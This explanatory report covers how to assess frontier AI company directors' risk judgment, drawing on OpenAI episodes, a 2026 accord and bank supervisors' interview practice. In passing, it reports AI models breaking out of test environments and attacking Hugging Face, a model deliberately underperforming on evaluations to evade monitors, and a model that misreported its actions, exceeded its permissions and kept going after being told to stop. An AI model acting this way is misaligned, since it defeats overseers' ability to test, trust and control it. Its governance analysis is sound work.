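# Assessing directors' AI risk judgment through interviews, case exercises and tabletop simulations

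## What directors of AI companies decide, and why a CV does not show how they would decide

A company's board of directors guides its strategy, chooses its chief executive and answers to its shareholders. The board of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, may also have to decide whether to release a new model to the public while questions about its safety remain open.

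People appointing a director to such a board want to know beforehand how the person would handle that decision. They can test the candidate with an interview, a file of documents to work through or a simulated crisis. These tests are fairly easy to run, but it is much less certain that they show how a person would act when the stakes are real.

### What a board does and what reaches it

Under the corporate governance principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the board reviews strategy and major spending, oversees risk management, and selects, monitors and, if necessary, replaces the chief executive. It also sets the company's risk appetite, the type and degree of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Releasing a model with a known but poorly understood hazard is a decision about risk appetite.

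Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care obliges them to act in good faith, diligently and on a fully informed basis, and in some countries the standard is what a reasonably prudent person would do in similar circumstances. The duty of loyalty is owed to the company and all its shareholders, so a director who owes her seat to one investor may not simply act as that investor's delegate. The OECD also holds that directors who decided diligently and in good faith should be protected from lawsuits if the decision turns out badly. On this view, directors should be judged on how they reached a decision, given what they could have known, and a test of a candidate can sensibly judge the same thing.

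Some directors are also managers. An executive director runs part of the company day to day, has staff, and can ask an engineer directly what happened. A non-executive director holds no management post. She comes in for meetings, reads papers that management has prepared, and spends the rest of her time on other work. (In countries with two-tier boards, non-executives sit on a separate supervisory board; elsewhere both kinds of director sit on the same board.) Her role exists because someone outside management has to judge its work. However, the OECD observes that non-executives do not typically have the same access to information as key managers.

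Suppose an engineer tests a model and writes a twelve-page report, including a paragraph on the tests she had no time to run. Her team leader cuts this to two pages for the head of safety. The head of safety agrees a summary with the product team, and the chief executive's office reduces the summary to one line on a slide, "No evidence of serious risk". Nobody has lied, but the director who reads the slide cannot tell whether the staff looked hard and found nothing or ran out of time, and that difference matters greatly to her decision.

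The OECD's remedies are to give non-executives access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and to let them take independent outside advice at the company's expense. It adds that directors of a company that relies on complex risk models should know those models' possible shortcomings. Access and outside advice are sensible arrangements, but they only help if directors use them, and some directors will never ring the head of risk before a meeting.

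OpenAI provides an example of this filtering. Two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation of September 2026, reprinted in India as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no additional security protocols followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations. The company had also missed more direct warning signs in the weeks before that breach, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes such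 concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

None of this shows what OpenAI's directors knew. But a director who had asked those executives for a briefing on testing would have heard from people who had already decided that the warning did not justify a delay.

### An unclear finding and a launch date

Two situations are especially hard for a director to judge. One is an ambiguous dangerous-capability finding. This is a test result that suggests a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, but that competent people can read either way.

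A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. Testers ask a new model for help with the steps towards a dangerous pathogen. In nine of forty runs, it gives advice that seems to go beyond what a novice could find alone. Three biologists review the advice. Two think it would work and one thinks it would not. The company's policy forbids release if a model offers "meaningful" help, but nobody has defined the word. Another round of tests would take six weeks, and the release date is in ten days.

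The board can approve the release, refuse it, restrict it to a few vetted customers, or postpone the decision and say what evidence it wants. None of these is obviously right. Six weeks of delay would be expensive and the finding may be a false alarm, but it may also be the only warning the company gets. An assessor learns little from a director's decision alone, and more from what she asks before making it, such as how the testers chose the forty runs or what the dissenting biologist objected to, and from whether she can name a result that would change her mind.

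The other situation is launch pressure, meaning commercial, competitive or social pressure on a board to approve a release before its safety questions are settled. For example, a rival may have announced a model for next week, the sales team may have promised the new model to large customers, and the chief executive and most others in the room may be tired of the subject. A good director can't shut all of this out, because the OECD counts an adequate return for shareholders among a board's chief responsibilities. She has to give the commercial case its due weight and no more, and she may have to do so as the only person in the room who is still objecting.

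The two situations will often occur together, but they are worth separating because people can fail at one and not the other. A director who interprets evidence well may give way as soon as the chief executive looks annoyed, and a stubborn director may hold out for weeks over a finding they have misunderstood.

### The accord's committees

The question of who can do this work became pressing in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the signatories accepted four layers of control:

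- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how they behave, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company fixes the problems they identify

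The fourth layer gives a small committee of directors a job that few boards had spelled out before. *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary in The National Law Review, argues for the committee on the grounds that a company may have very large financial reasons to deploy a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks, and that the committee is a way to bring those risks before people whose job is to oversee management. It also notes that the accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and that it leaves open how the committee should work and what it must do if an auditor reports a serious problem.

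Deadlines for these commitments followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and had committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, because each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

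If the companies keep to these dates, a committee could first meet a month or less after the auditor is appointed, so its members may have little audit work to read and will have to ask for what is missing.

The published accounts of the accord mention only one qualification for these members, independence, and the December milestones add no others. Independence is worth having, but boards tend to establish it by ruling out certain ties. The OECD notes that national codes often define an independent director by listing the ties she must not have to the company, its managers, its auditor or its large shareholders, and it suggests adding positive examples of the qualities that make independence effective. A person can have none of these ties and still be unable to follow a safety report or unwilling to contradict anyone.

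*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, does not describe any check on directors' competence to act on an AI auditor's report either, though California has enacted laws that create a process for validating the auditors. An advisory committee has recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, make companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes strong corporate governance among its principles.

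This is fairly normal outside finance. The OECD gives financial institutions as an example of companies whose directors need certain qualifications, and expects that directors elsewhere may have to learn the right skills after appointment, through training or other means. It leaves the company's board, often with the help of a nomination committee, to define what knowledge and expertise it needs and to find people who have it. The companies will therefore have to work out for themselves what competence means for the accord's committees and how to recognise it. Because committee members come from the board, this applies to sitting directors as well as new candidates.

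### What a CV leaves out

A CV is still useful. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that a candidate can follow a test report, and a list of past employers helps to expose ties that would compromise her independence. Ten years on a bank's risk committee suggest that she has at least seen problems reported to a committee late.

A CV does not record what a director decided. Boards decide collectively and mostly in private, so if a company avoided disaster, an outsider can tell very little about whether a particular director saw the danger, wanted to press on or said nothing. Good results can come from good judgment, cautious colleagues or luck. A certificate in AI governance is also limited evidence, because exam questions are clear and have answers, whereas a director's hard cases are those in which experts disagree and the papers are incomplete. Interviews, case exercises and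 tabletop simulations are meant to show more directly how a director decides.

In an **interview**, assessors ask the candidate about decisions she has made or might have to make. The stronger version is the structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and assessors rate the answers on a fixed scale. They may use an anchored rating scale, which describes observable behaviour for each point, so that a four means roughly the same to every assessor. An interviewer can ask about things a degree certificate doesn't record, such as what the candidate knew when she agreed to a risky project, what she did when a manager's figures did not add up, and when she last changed her mind and why. The main concern is that assessors only hear what candidates say, and people shortlisted for a board seat are usually good at talking.

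In a **case exercise**, the candidate reads a file of realistic documents, reaches a decision and defends it. The file might hold a test report, a sales forecast, a confident memo from the head of product and, near the back, a short email from an engineer who disagrees. Assessors can see how she uses what she knows, including whether she finds the email, whether she notices that the test runs are counted differently in the report and the memo, which missing document she asks for, and whether she draws her conclusion from the evidence or held it from the start.

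A **simulation** adds other people and time pressure. In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles in an unfolding crisis and discuss how to respond. In a wargame, their decisions also change what happens next, and they usually face opponents. The organisers introduce new information, called injects, such as news that a competitor has just launched. An assessor can observe whether the candidate holds her position when the person playing the chief executive presses her, whether she drops it for a reason or because she is worn down, and whether she draws out the safety lead whom everyone keeps interrupting. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a real board meeting, though the candidate knows that nobody will be hurt.

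Organisations can also combine methods. An assessment centre, for example, is a set of job-like exercises that several trained assessors observe and rate.

### How to tell whether a test is any good

Reliability is how consistently different assessors, or repeated tests, give the same person the same score. If one teacher gives an essay 80 and another gives the same essay 45, the marking is unreliable, and the pupil's grade depends mostly on which teacher marks it.

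Predictive validity is how strongly test scores correlate with later job performance, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a café owner scores one coffee made by each applicant, hires them all, and a year later compares the scores with how well each person turned out. The predictive validity is high if the people who made the best coffees became her best staff, and near 0 if she sees no pattern. The square of the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that goes along with differences in the scores, so for a correlation of 0.5 that share is only a quarter.

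A test can be reliable without being valid. Two assessors may agree perfectly on how confident a candidate sounded, even if confidence has no bearing on how she would vote. But an unreliable test cannot be very valid, because scores that depend on who is marking cannot predict much. On the usual statistical model, predictive validity can be no higher than the square root of reliability. If two assessors' ratings correlate at 0.49, neither assessor's ratings can be expected to correlate above 0.7 with later performance, even if that performance were measured perfectly. Nobody can measure directors' performance perfectly, and a nomination committee has fewer chances to observe it than the café owner, whose staff make coffee every day.

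It is unclear whether any AI developer, or any regulator of AI companies, already tests prospective directors in these ways. No such test appears in the accounts of the accord or of the December milestones. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company could interview or drill its candidates privately, and the accord does not require signatories to publish even their audit reports. Some financial supervisors already do part of this in banking, where they hold suitability interviews to examine whether a person is fit to be a bank director.

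## Deciding what to test

Before choosing between an interview, a case exercise and a simulation, the committee needs a short list of things that directors do well or badly, described so that an observer could see them happen. "Sound judgment about AI risk" is too vague to tell assessors what to look for. Two assessors could watch the same candidate refuse a release, and one would call it sound judgment while the other called it timidity.

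### The critical incident technique

Psychologists have an established method for making such a list, described in Flanagan's *The critical incident technique* (1954). It grew out of his wartime work on aircrew selection for the US Army Air Forces. It starts from what people have actually done in the job rather than from general opinions about what a good pilot or director is like.

An interviewer finds people who have done the job or watched it closely, and asks each to describe an occasion when it went notably well or badly. The occasion must have actually happened, according to the reference website Changing Minds. The interviewer then asks what the person did, what worked and what did not. Once there are enough stories, somebody sorts them into groups of similar behaviour.

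Suppose a committee collects three stories about boards. A former director remembers a colleague who called the laboratory the night before a vote and learned that the testers had never let the model use a web browser. A safety manager remembers a director who asked how many test runs there had been, wrote down the number and said nothing more. A company secretary remembers a board that approved a launch based on one slide. The committee groups these stories together because they all show how directors respond to gaps in a test. The stories also range from good to bad, which will help the committee write a rating scale later.

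"Reviews safety reports" is an accurate entry in a list of a director's tasks, but it doesn't show an assessor what a good review looks like. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, a journal article, therefore recommends using the technique alongside task analysis. Researchers who wanted to rate surgeons' conduct in the operating theatre, separately from their surgical skill, also began this way, by interviewing 27 consultants about memorable cases.

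Changing Minds points out that the method depends on people's memory and their willingness to talk. People remember dramatic and recent events best, and they tend to describe a decision as wise if it turned out well. An interviewer can reduce this hindsight bias by first asking what the director knew and did at the time, and then asking how things ended.

Very few people have sat on the boards of frontier AI developers, and many of them will feel bound to keep quiet, so a committee may have to start from the public record, mostly company announcements and press reports. The four episodes below all come from OpenAI. Another developer should add its own incidents, including some routine launches where nothing went wrong.

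### Four episodes at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within a week the board agreed to reinstate him. Most of the directors who had removed him then gave up their seats. They had published so little of their evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they were wrong to dismiss him or wrong to give in. Either way, they seem to have had no response ready when the staff and investors objected, and directors who challenge a popular chief executive should expect to need one.

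In 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, the new committee can delay a release, and Altman, who sat on the earlier version, was not a member.

The next episode concerns Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in the model. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances, and outside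 experts had not settled the matter. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest.

Altman, meanwhile, wrote that the company was working to make the model generally available and did not want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

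In August, a director could have asked who, if anyone, had judged that OpenAI's new security controls met its Critical standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. The August announcement lists the new controls but doesn't name anyone who made that judgment.

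OpenAI had also stopped work that summer after its models attacked Hugging Face. It knew by then that agents could break out of a test, but not which other work was exposed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted the research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each one before letting it resume. The company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

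The same document sets a rule for future alarms. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A board can't convene that quickly, but directors can agree beforehand which activities stop by default and how many false alarms the company will accept.

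In the last episode, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, on 28 September 2026. It had meant to launch the model within days or weeks, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks unaided, but worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at staying within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Persistence helps a model finish a job, but it can also make the model continue after being told to stop.

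Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but reporters did not say where the bar was or how far short the model fell. It is unclear whether the decision was final, since Beaumont (2026) describes a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while other outlets report that OpenAI dropped the release.

Beaumont reports that researchers had voiced the concerns. The accounts don't identify anyone who argued for launching, though OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was due the next day and would have been an obvious place to show a new model. But there was also pressure to delay, because the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown. Holding back a model that week may have taken less courage than in a quieter week, so a test should sometimes put pressure on a candidate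 to delay.

Of these four episodes, only the dismissal of Altman clearly shows a board making a decision. In the published accounts of the other three, the board plays no part, although it may have acted in private. This fits the *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. A director on such a committee will mostly review decisions that management has already made, so a test that gives the candidate an open choice between launch and delay leaves out much of the job.

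### Six behaviours

For each episode, a committee can ask what good and bad handling would have looked like, and then group the answers. One reasonable grouping is this:

1. **She asks what a test could have missed.** She treats a result as the product of a method, and wants to know how the testers got it.
2. **She says what evidence would change her mind.** She does this before the evidence arrives and specifically enough that a colleague could hold her to it. There is a precedent in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company records why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold.
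3. **She separates the safety question from the commercial one.** She works out how dangerous the model is before asking what the launch is worth, and her estimate of the danger does not shrink as the sales forecast grows. She then weighs the two openly.
4. **She holds her position against a persuasive chief executive.** She gives it up if she hears a new fact or a better argument, and can say which one it was. Repeating herself more loudly earns nothing.
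5. **She acts without certainty when waiting is also a decision.** She looks for a step that limits the harm and that the company can reverse, as OpenAI did when it paused only the Astra work that was not yet secure.
6. **She finds out who is deciding, and when.** If management has already settled the matter, she asks what is left for the board. If the board will not see the test report until after the launch, she gets the date changed.

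The list does not require directors to be cautious or bold, because an assessor cannot observe these traits directly and will guess at them from a candidate's manner.

The grouping depends partly on who does it. Another committee might merge the second behaviour with the fifth, since knowing what would change your mind helps you act in the meantime. The committee can check its grouping by giving the same incidents, unsorted, to someone who has not seen the list. If she sorts them very differently, the committee has probably written down its own opinions and should collect more incidents.

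### A rating scale for one behaviour

Assessors also need a standard for how well a director must perform each behaviour. The anchored rating scale below sets that standard for the first one, which is asking what a test could have missed.

The scale has to allow for errors in both directions, and Astra provides an example of each. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, in which case the score would exaggerate its ability. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than the previous model, and in the process it found and used two unknown flaws.

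Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught. Users may also find better ways to draw an ability out of a model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats a one-off attempt to measure a capability as a lower bound.

| Score | What the assessors see | What they might hear |
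|---|---|---|
| 1 | She takes the result at face value. She asks nothing about how the testers worked, or asks only for the headline figure. If someone mentions a gap in the testing, she does not follow it up. | "The team found no serious risk, so I'm comfortable." |
| 3 | Without prompting, she asks about at least one limit of the test, such as its length or the number of runs. She considers errors in one direction only, or does not explain how the gap could have affected the result. | "Six days sounds short. Did they have enough time?" |
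| 5 | Without prompting, she explains one way the test could make the model look safer than it is and one way it could make it look more dangerous. She says which matters more in this case and names a check that would help to settle it. | "Did they let it use a browser? Customers will, so that's my bigger worry, and I'd like it tried. It may also have seen these exercises before, which would make it look cleverer than it is." |

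Assessors give a 2 or a 4 to a performance that falls between two descriptions. They do not count questions, because a candidate who asks fifteen questions about the number of runs has still looked at only one limit. They also give no extra credit for technical vocabulary. A candidate who says "it may have seen these exercises before" has made the same point as one who says "contamination", and a former machine-learning researcher should not get a 5 just for using that word.

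The scale also leaves out what the candidate would do with the result of her check, because the second behaviour covers that and scoring it here too would count one good answer twice. The descriptions are a first draft, and a committee should have two assessors try them on the same recording before using them on a real candidate.

### Scoring the reasoning or the decision

The three descriptions deliberately leave out whether the candidate launches or delays. This is the most debatable choice in the design.

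Experts disagree about how large the risks from AI are, and a director's own estimate can determine whether she delays a launch. Suppose a delay would cost a company $100 million and eliminate the risk of a harm that would cost $200 billion. (The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Counting only the money, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above 1 in 2,000. A director who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects a loss of $200 million from launching, so she delays, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects a loss of $2 million, so she launches. Both have reasoned correctly from their estimates, but a test that gives marks for delay would pass the first and fail the second because of their prior beliefs about the risk.

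Such a test would gradually fill a board with people who share the assessors' view of AI. It would also be easy to pass without good judgment, since candidates would soon learn which answer the company wanted.

Delay is not always the safe choice either. Anthropic, a rival developer, argues in its safety policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI believes that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Both companies make money by releasing models, which is a reason for some suspicion of these arguments, but a candidate can hold either view honestly and may be right.

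There is still a good case for scoring the decision. The decision is what affects the public, who don't benefit from a director's excellent questions if she then approves every launch. Reasoning is also easier to fake, particularly for people with decades of practice at speaking in meetings. And scoring the reasoning doesn't remove the influence of the assessors' own opinions, because most people find an argument more convincing when they already agree with its conclusion.

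On balance the reasoning should carry most of the score, provided that the assessors also check whether the candidate's decision follows from it. They can do this without knowing the right answer. Suppose she decides to launch and says that three more successful runs would change her mind. The assessors then hand her a note reporting three more successful runs. If she launches anyway and finds a fresh reason for it, they have learned something important about her, and they would have learned the same about a candidate who called for a delay, got the reassurance she had asked for and promptly asked for something else. (Some people will have a good reason for thinking again, so the assessors should ask for it before they mark her down.)

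The assessors need checking too, which a committee can do by asking one person who is very worried about AI and one who is sceptical to mark the same recordings separately. If the worried assessor consistently gives higher marks to candidates who delay, and the sceptic to those who launch, the scale is still measuring agreement with the assessor and the committee should rewrite it.

One weakness of this approach is that a candidate can be perfectly consistent and still start from an absurd estimate. Someone who puts the chance of harm at one in a trillion will launch almost anything, and no likely test result will change her decision. The assessors can ask for the basis of her figure and mark her down if she has none, but they will need some other protection against the worst decisions.

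### Decisions that fail on any view

A few decisions are bad enough to fail a candidate however well she explains them. A decision should count as one of these if someone who thinks the risks from AI are tiny and someone who thinks they are enormous would both object to it. One example is hiding a dangerous-capability finding from the other directors or the auditor, because either person would want the board to know what it is voting on. Another is telling the public that the company has completed a test when the candidate knows it has not.

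Breaking the company's own rules is a harder case. Suppose the candidate accepts that a model is Critical, that the company has specified no safeguards for it, and that its policy says development must stop, but she still votes to continue. A sceptic might sympathise because the candidate thinks the policy is far too strict, but she can openly propose changing it. The sceptic, too, should object to a director ignoring a published rule that customers and governments may be relying on.

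An obvious way around this is to change the rule first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper calling for binding federal rules, claims that all three leading developers have retreated from or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. A candidate should not fail merely for voting to amend a policy, since early rules are often poor and companies should revise them as they learn. But if the chief executive proposes the amendment at the same meeting as the launch, the assessors should ask the candidate whether she would support it if no model were awaiting launch, and pay close attention to her answer.

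A candidate who would refuse every release, whatever the evidence, does not fail this standard, because some people sincerely believe that nobody should build these systems. The committee may well decide that such a person cannot direct a company that sells them. That would be an honest reason to turn her down, but the committee should record it as a disagreement about the business rather than as a low score for judgment.

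Before meeting any candidates, the committee should list the decisions that would fail a candidate. Otherwise, if someone it dislikes approves the launch, it will be tempted to add that decision to the list.

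## How bank supervisors interview prospective directors

A committee that knows which behaviours it wants still has to meet the candidates to find out who has them. In the euro area, for example, the European Central Bank (ECB) can reject a large bank's choice of director, and it normally interviews candidates for the most senior posts before deciding.

Dutch supervisors have examined directors in this way for longer. They tested directors' expertise before the 2008 financial crisis, but less thoroughly. Official inquiries after the crisis concluded that the management and oversight of financial firms had to improve. From July 2012, supervisory board members also had to pass an assessment, including those already serving. *External evaluation of the assessment procedure performed by the AFM and DNB* (Ottow, Hommen and Stoker, 2016) describes how the assessments worked and what candidates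 thought of them.

### The European Central Bank's procedure

Since November 2014, the ECB has decided on directors' appointments at the banks it supervises directly. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out the steps. The bank chooses the candidate and is mainly responsible for her suitability. It submits a questionnaire, her CV and a confirmation that she is suitable. The ECB and the national supervisor then consider her experience, her reputation, her conflicts of interest and independence of mind, the time she can give to the job, and what she adds to the board as a whole.

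Bank supervisors do much of their assessment of prospective directors on paper. The ECB ordinarily presumes that a candidate has enough experience if her years in relevant posts reach a set threshold. If they fall short, the bank can point to something that makes up for the gap.

The ECB requires an interview for a new chief executive or chair at a stand-alone bank or at the top bank in a group. Where a holding company heads the group, the rule applies to the group's largest bank, and among cooperative banks to the central body. The ECB can waive the interview for a good reason, for instance if the new chief executive already sits on the board. It decides case by case whether to interview candidates for all other posts, so an ordinary non-executive whose papers raise no concerns can join the board of a large bank without an interview.

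The first interview is a general one, which the ECB calls "informative". It covers:

- the duties of the post and the knowledge and experience the candidate brings to it
- her view of the bank's main risks and challenges, and her own part in managing them
- her ability to read the bank's financial information, pick out the key issues and put suitable controls in place
- her ability to judge whether the bank's governance and controls work
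- her knowledge of the market, the rules, and climate and environmental risks
- her other commitments, and her understanding of what the supervisors expect from her

Questions on most of these topics test what the candidate knows. Asking for her view of the bank's main risks comes closer to testing judgment, if the interviewers know the bank well enough to press her on it. Suppose a candidate for the chair of a regional bank names cyberattacks as its biggest risk. That answer is respectable but would suit any bank in Europe, and an interviewer who didn't know this one well would probably accept it. But one of the interviewers supervises the bank and knows that a third of its loans went to property developers in one city. He can ask why she left them out and what she would want to see about them at her first board meeting.

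If concerns remain, the ECB may hold a second, "specific" interview about the facts behind them, such as a court case, a dismissal from a position of trust, a lost licence, or signs that the candidate was not open with a supervisor in the past. The ECB can also skip the first interview and hold this one if the documents already show a problem. It has a legal right to obtain oral explanations from any person, so a candidate cannot simply decline to discuss these matters.

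Candidates have some protection. They get written notice of the time and place, and the panel may send them documents beforehand. They may bring a legal adviser, although the ECB does not ordinarily expect them to. The ECB selects panel members for their seniority and checks them for conflicts of interest. It may record the interview or write minutes for the candidate to approve and sign. In principle, it should record every specific interview and send the candidate a copy.

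The ECB also requires panels to conduct interviews in an "orderly and structured way". But the guide's chapter on interviews has no rating scale, so two panels could judge the same answer about property loans differently.

### Approval, refusal and the options in between

The ECB either approves or refuses a candidate, and it can attach recommendations, obligations or conditions to an approval. A recommendation is not binding. An obligation requires the bank to do something, such as report on a pending court case, but failing to do it does not automatically make the director unfit. A condition is stricter, because the approval lapses or never takes effect if the candidate does not meet it. The ECB may impose a condition only where it could otherwise refuse the candidate and the shortcoming is easy to remedy.

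A condition has to be specific, quick to meet and easy to check. If the candidate has already taken her seat, the deadline should ideally be no more than six months away. Conditions suit gaps in knowledge, because the candidate can take a course and the bank can report that she finished it. It seems hard to write a condition for a candidate who gives in too readily to the chief executive.

Before it refuses a candidate or imposes most kinds of condition, the ECB must give the bank and, where relevant, the candidate at least two weeks to respond, usually in writing. It can change its decision after reading the response. The right to respond does not apply to conditions that everyone has already agreed to. European guidelines allow four months for the whole procedure.

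National law determines whether a candidate has to wait for the ECB's approval before she starts. In some countries she can take her seat first, so a refusal means removing someone already in the job. The ECB invites the largest banks in those countries to submit the documents of prospective executives as soon as the bank clearly intends to appoint them.

The ECB can also reassess a director later if new facts emerge. Possible triggers include findings that she failed to prevent severe breaches in her own area, made decisions that harmed the sound management of the bank, or repeatedly missed meetings. The ECB can remove a director who no longer meets the requirements. A supervisor with this power can accept more uncertainty at the interview because it can watch her work later and act on what it sees.

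### Dutch practice

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), shares the work of assessing prospective directors with the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM). DNB's *Initial assessment* (2016), a factsheet last updated in May 2022, says that DNB completes most assessments without an interview. It is more likely to interview nominees for chief executive, chair or membership of a pension fund's investment committee, and people whose files leave something unclear.

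Two or three DNB officials conduct the interview. One specializes in assessing directors, and the others supervise the firm. ECB staff may join if the bank is large, and AFM staff may join if circumstances require it. The interview usually lasts no more than an hour and a half.

DNB advises candidates to prepare by reading the firm's public and internal documents and meeting its directors and the heads of its key functions. The firm can ask candidates to sign a confidentiality agreement first. This preparation makes the interview a fairer test, because a candidate who has seen the internal papers can reasonably be expected to discuss the firm in specific terms.

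A candidate may also bring someone to help her, such as a representative of the firm that nominated her. That person's presence may reassure her, but it could also make her less frank about the board she is about to join.

DNB asks candidates about the composition of the whole board and how it functions. Interviewers also want to know whether a prospective non-executive would challenge the executives, and they seem to have the most difficulty judging this. Several candidates told Ottow and colleagues that the supervisors seemed to have one approved style of boardroom behaviour in mind, which involved plenty of opposition. When interviewers told one of these candidates that every supervisory director must be able to take all decisions independently, the candidate replied that he or she had never taken a board decision alone. Another complained that the interviewers did not know what to do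 with the behavioural part of the assessment and had no explicit criteria for it.

The problem these people describe is real, although they had an interest in the outcome and some may have disliked being questioned. A board's behaviour depends on how its members interact, and an interview panel meets only one of them. She can describe how she would challenge a chief executive, but the panel cannot watch her do it. Some candidates suggested that supervisors should assess the board as a group instead.

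A case that DNB published shows how a panel can misread a candidate. The candidate came from abroad and had worked for listed companies outside the regulated sectors. In her first interview she gave only general answers, and the panel could not tell how she weighed different interests in her decisions. In her second she answered directly, and DNB found her fit for the post. She explained afterwards that she had not understood what a relationship with a supervisor involved, and so had not known what the panel expected of her. The first interview had apparently measured her familiarity with Dutch supervision. If DNB had decided after that interview, it might have rejected a candidate it later found suitable.

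### The Ottow committee's evaluation

By 2015, complaints about these interviews had led members of the Dutch parliament to press for an outside review. DNB and the AFM appointed a committee of three, chaired by Annetje Ottow, which worked from May to November 2016. It read 25 assessment files and held 54 interviews with 85 people, including 30 directors who had gone through an assessment, four members of parliament and several foreign supervisors.

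Ottow and colleagues evaluated the procedure and gave no opinion on whether DNB and the AFM had approved the right people. Their sample of 30 directors also leaned towards people with views on the process. Most came from larger firms and had been through at least one interview. Some had volunteered, the supervisors had suggested others, and the committee specifically asked them what needed improving. Most candidates in those years were approved on their paperwork alone and noticed little of the process. In an earlier survey by the Dutch insurers' association, a third of respondents viewed DNB's procedure positively, a third neutrally and a third negatively.

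The committee concluded that the two supervisors generally fulfilled their legal duties adequately, and it made 18 recommendations. Almost everyone it interviewed supported the assessments in principle. Their complaints were about how the supervisors carried them out.

Many candidates did not know what the panel would judge them on. They compared the interview to an exam without a syllabus, and the wait for a decision to a "black box". The committee had some sympathy, because it too had struggled to piece together the procedure, even with access to internal documents. Assessors relied heavily on tacit knowledge they had picked up from one another. This lets experienced assessors adapt to each case, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether they apply the same standard to everyone.

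Candidates also thought the panels cared too much about financial expertise. Panels asked some candidates detailed questions about Solvency II, the European capital rules for insurers, even though their firms had nominated them for other skills. DNB and the AFM said they valued diversity, and DNB had published examples of people it approved without a financial background. One had shown no factual knowledge of pensions but clearly explained what she would improve at the fund, and DNB accepted that her colleagues could cover the gap for a time. The committee still concluded that the supervisors were not doing enough in practice to encourage a range of expertise.

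The handling of refusals drew the sharpest criticism. An official would telephone the candidate and the firm to say that a negative decision was likely, and the firm would usually withdraw the application. No written decision followed, so the candidate never received written reasons. The candidate could not appeal either, because Dutch law treated the procedure as a matter between the supervisor and the firm, and a withdrawal left no decision to appeal against. DNB upheld only one of the 16 objections it dealt with in assessment cases between 2012 and 2015.

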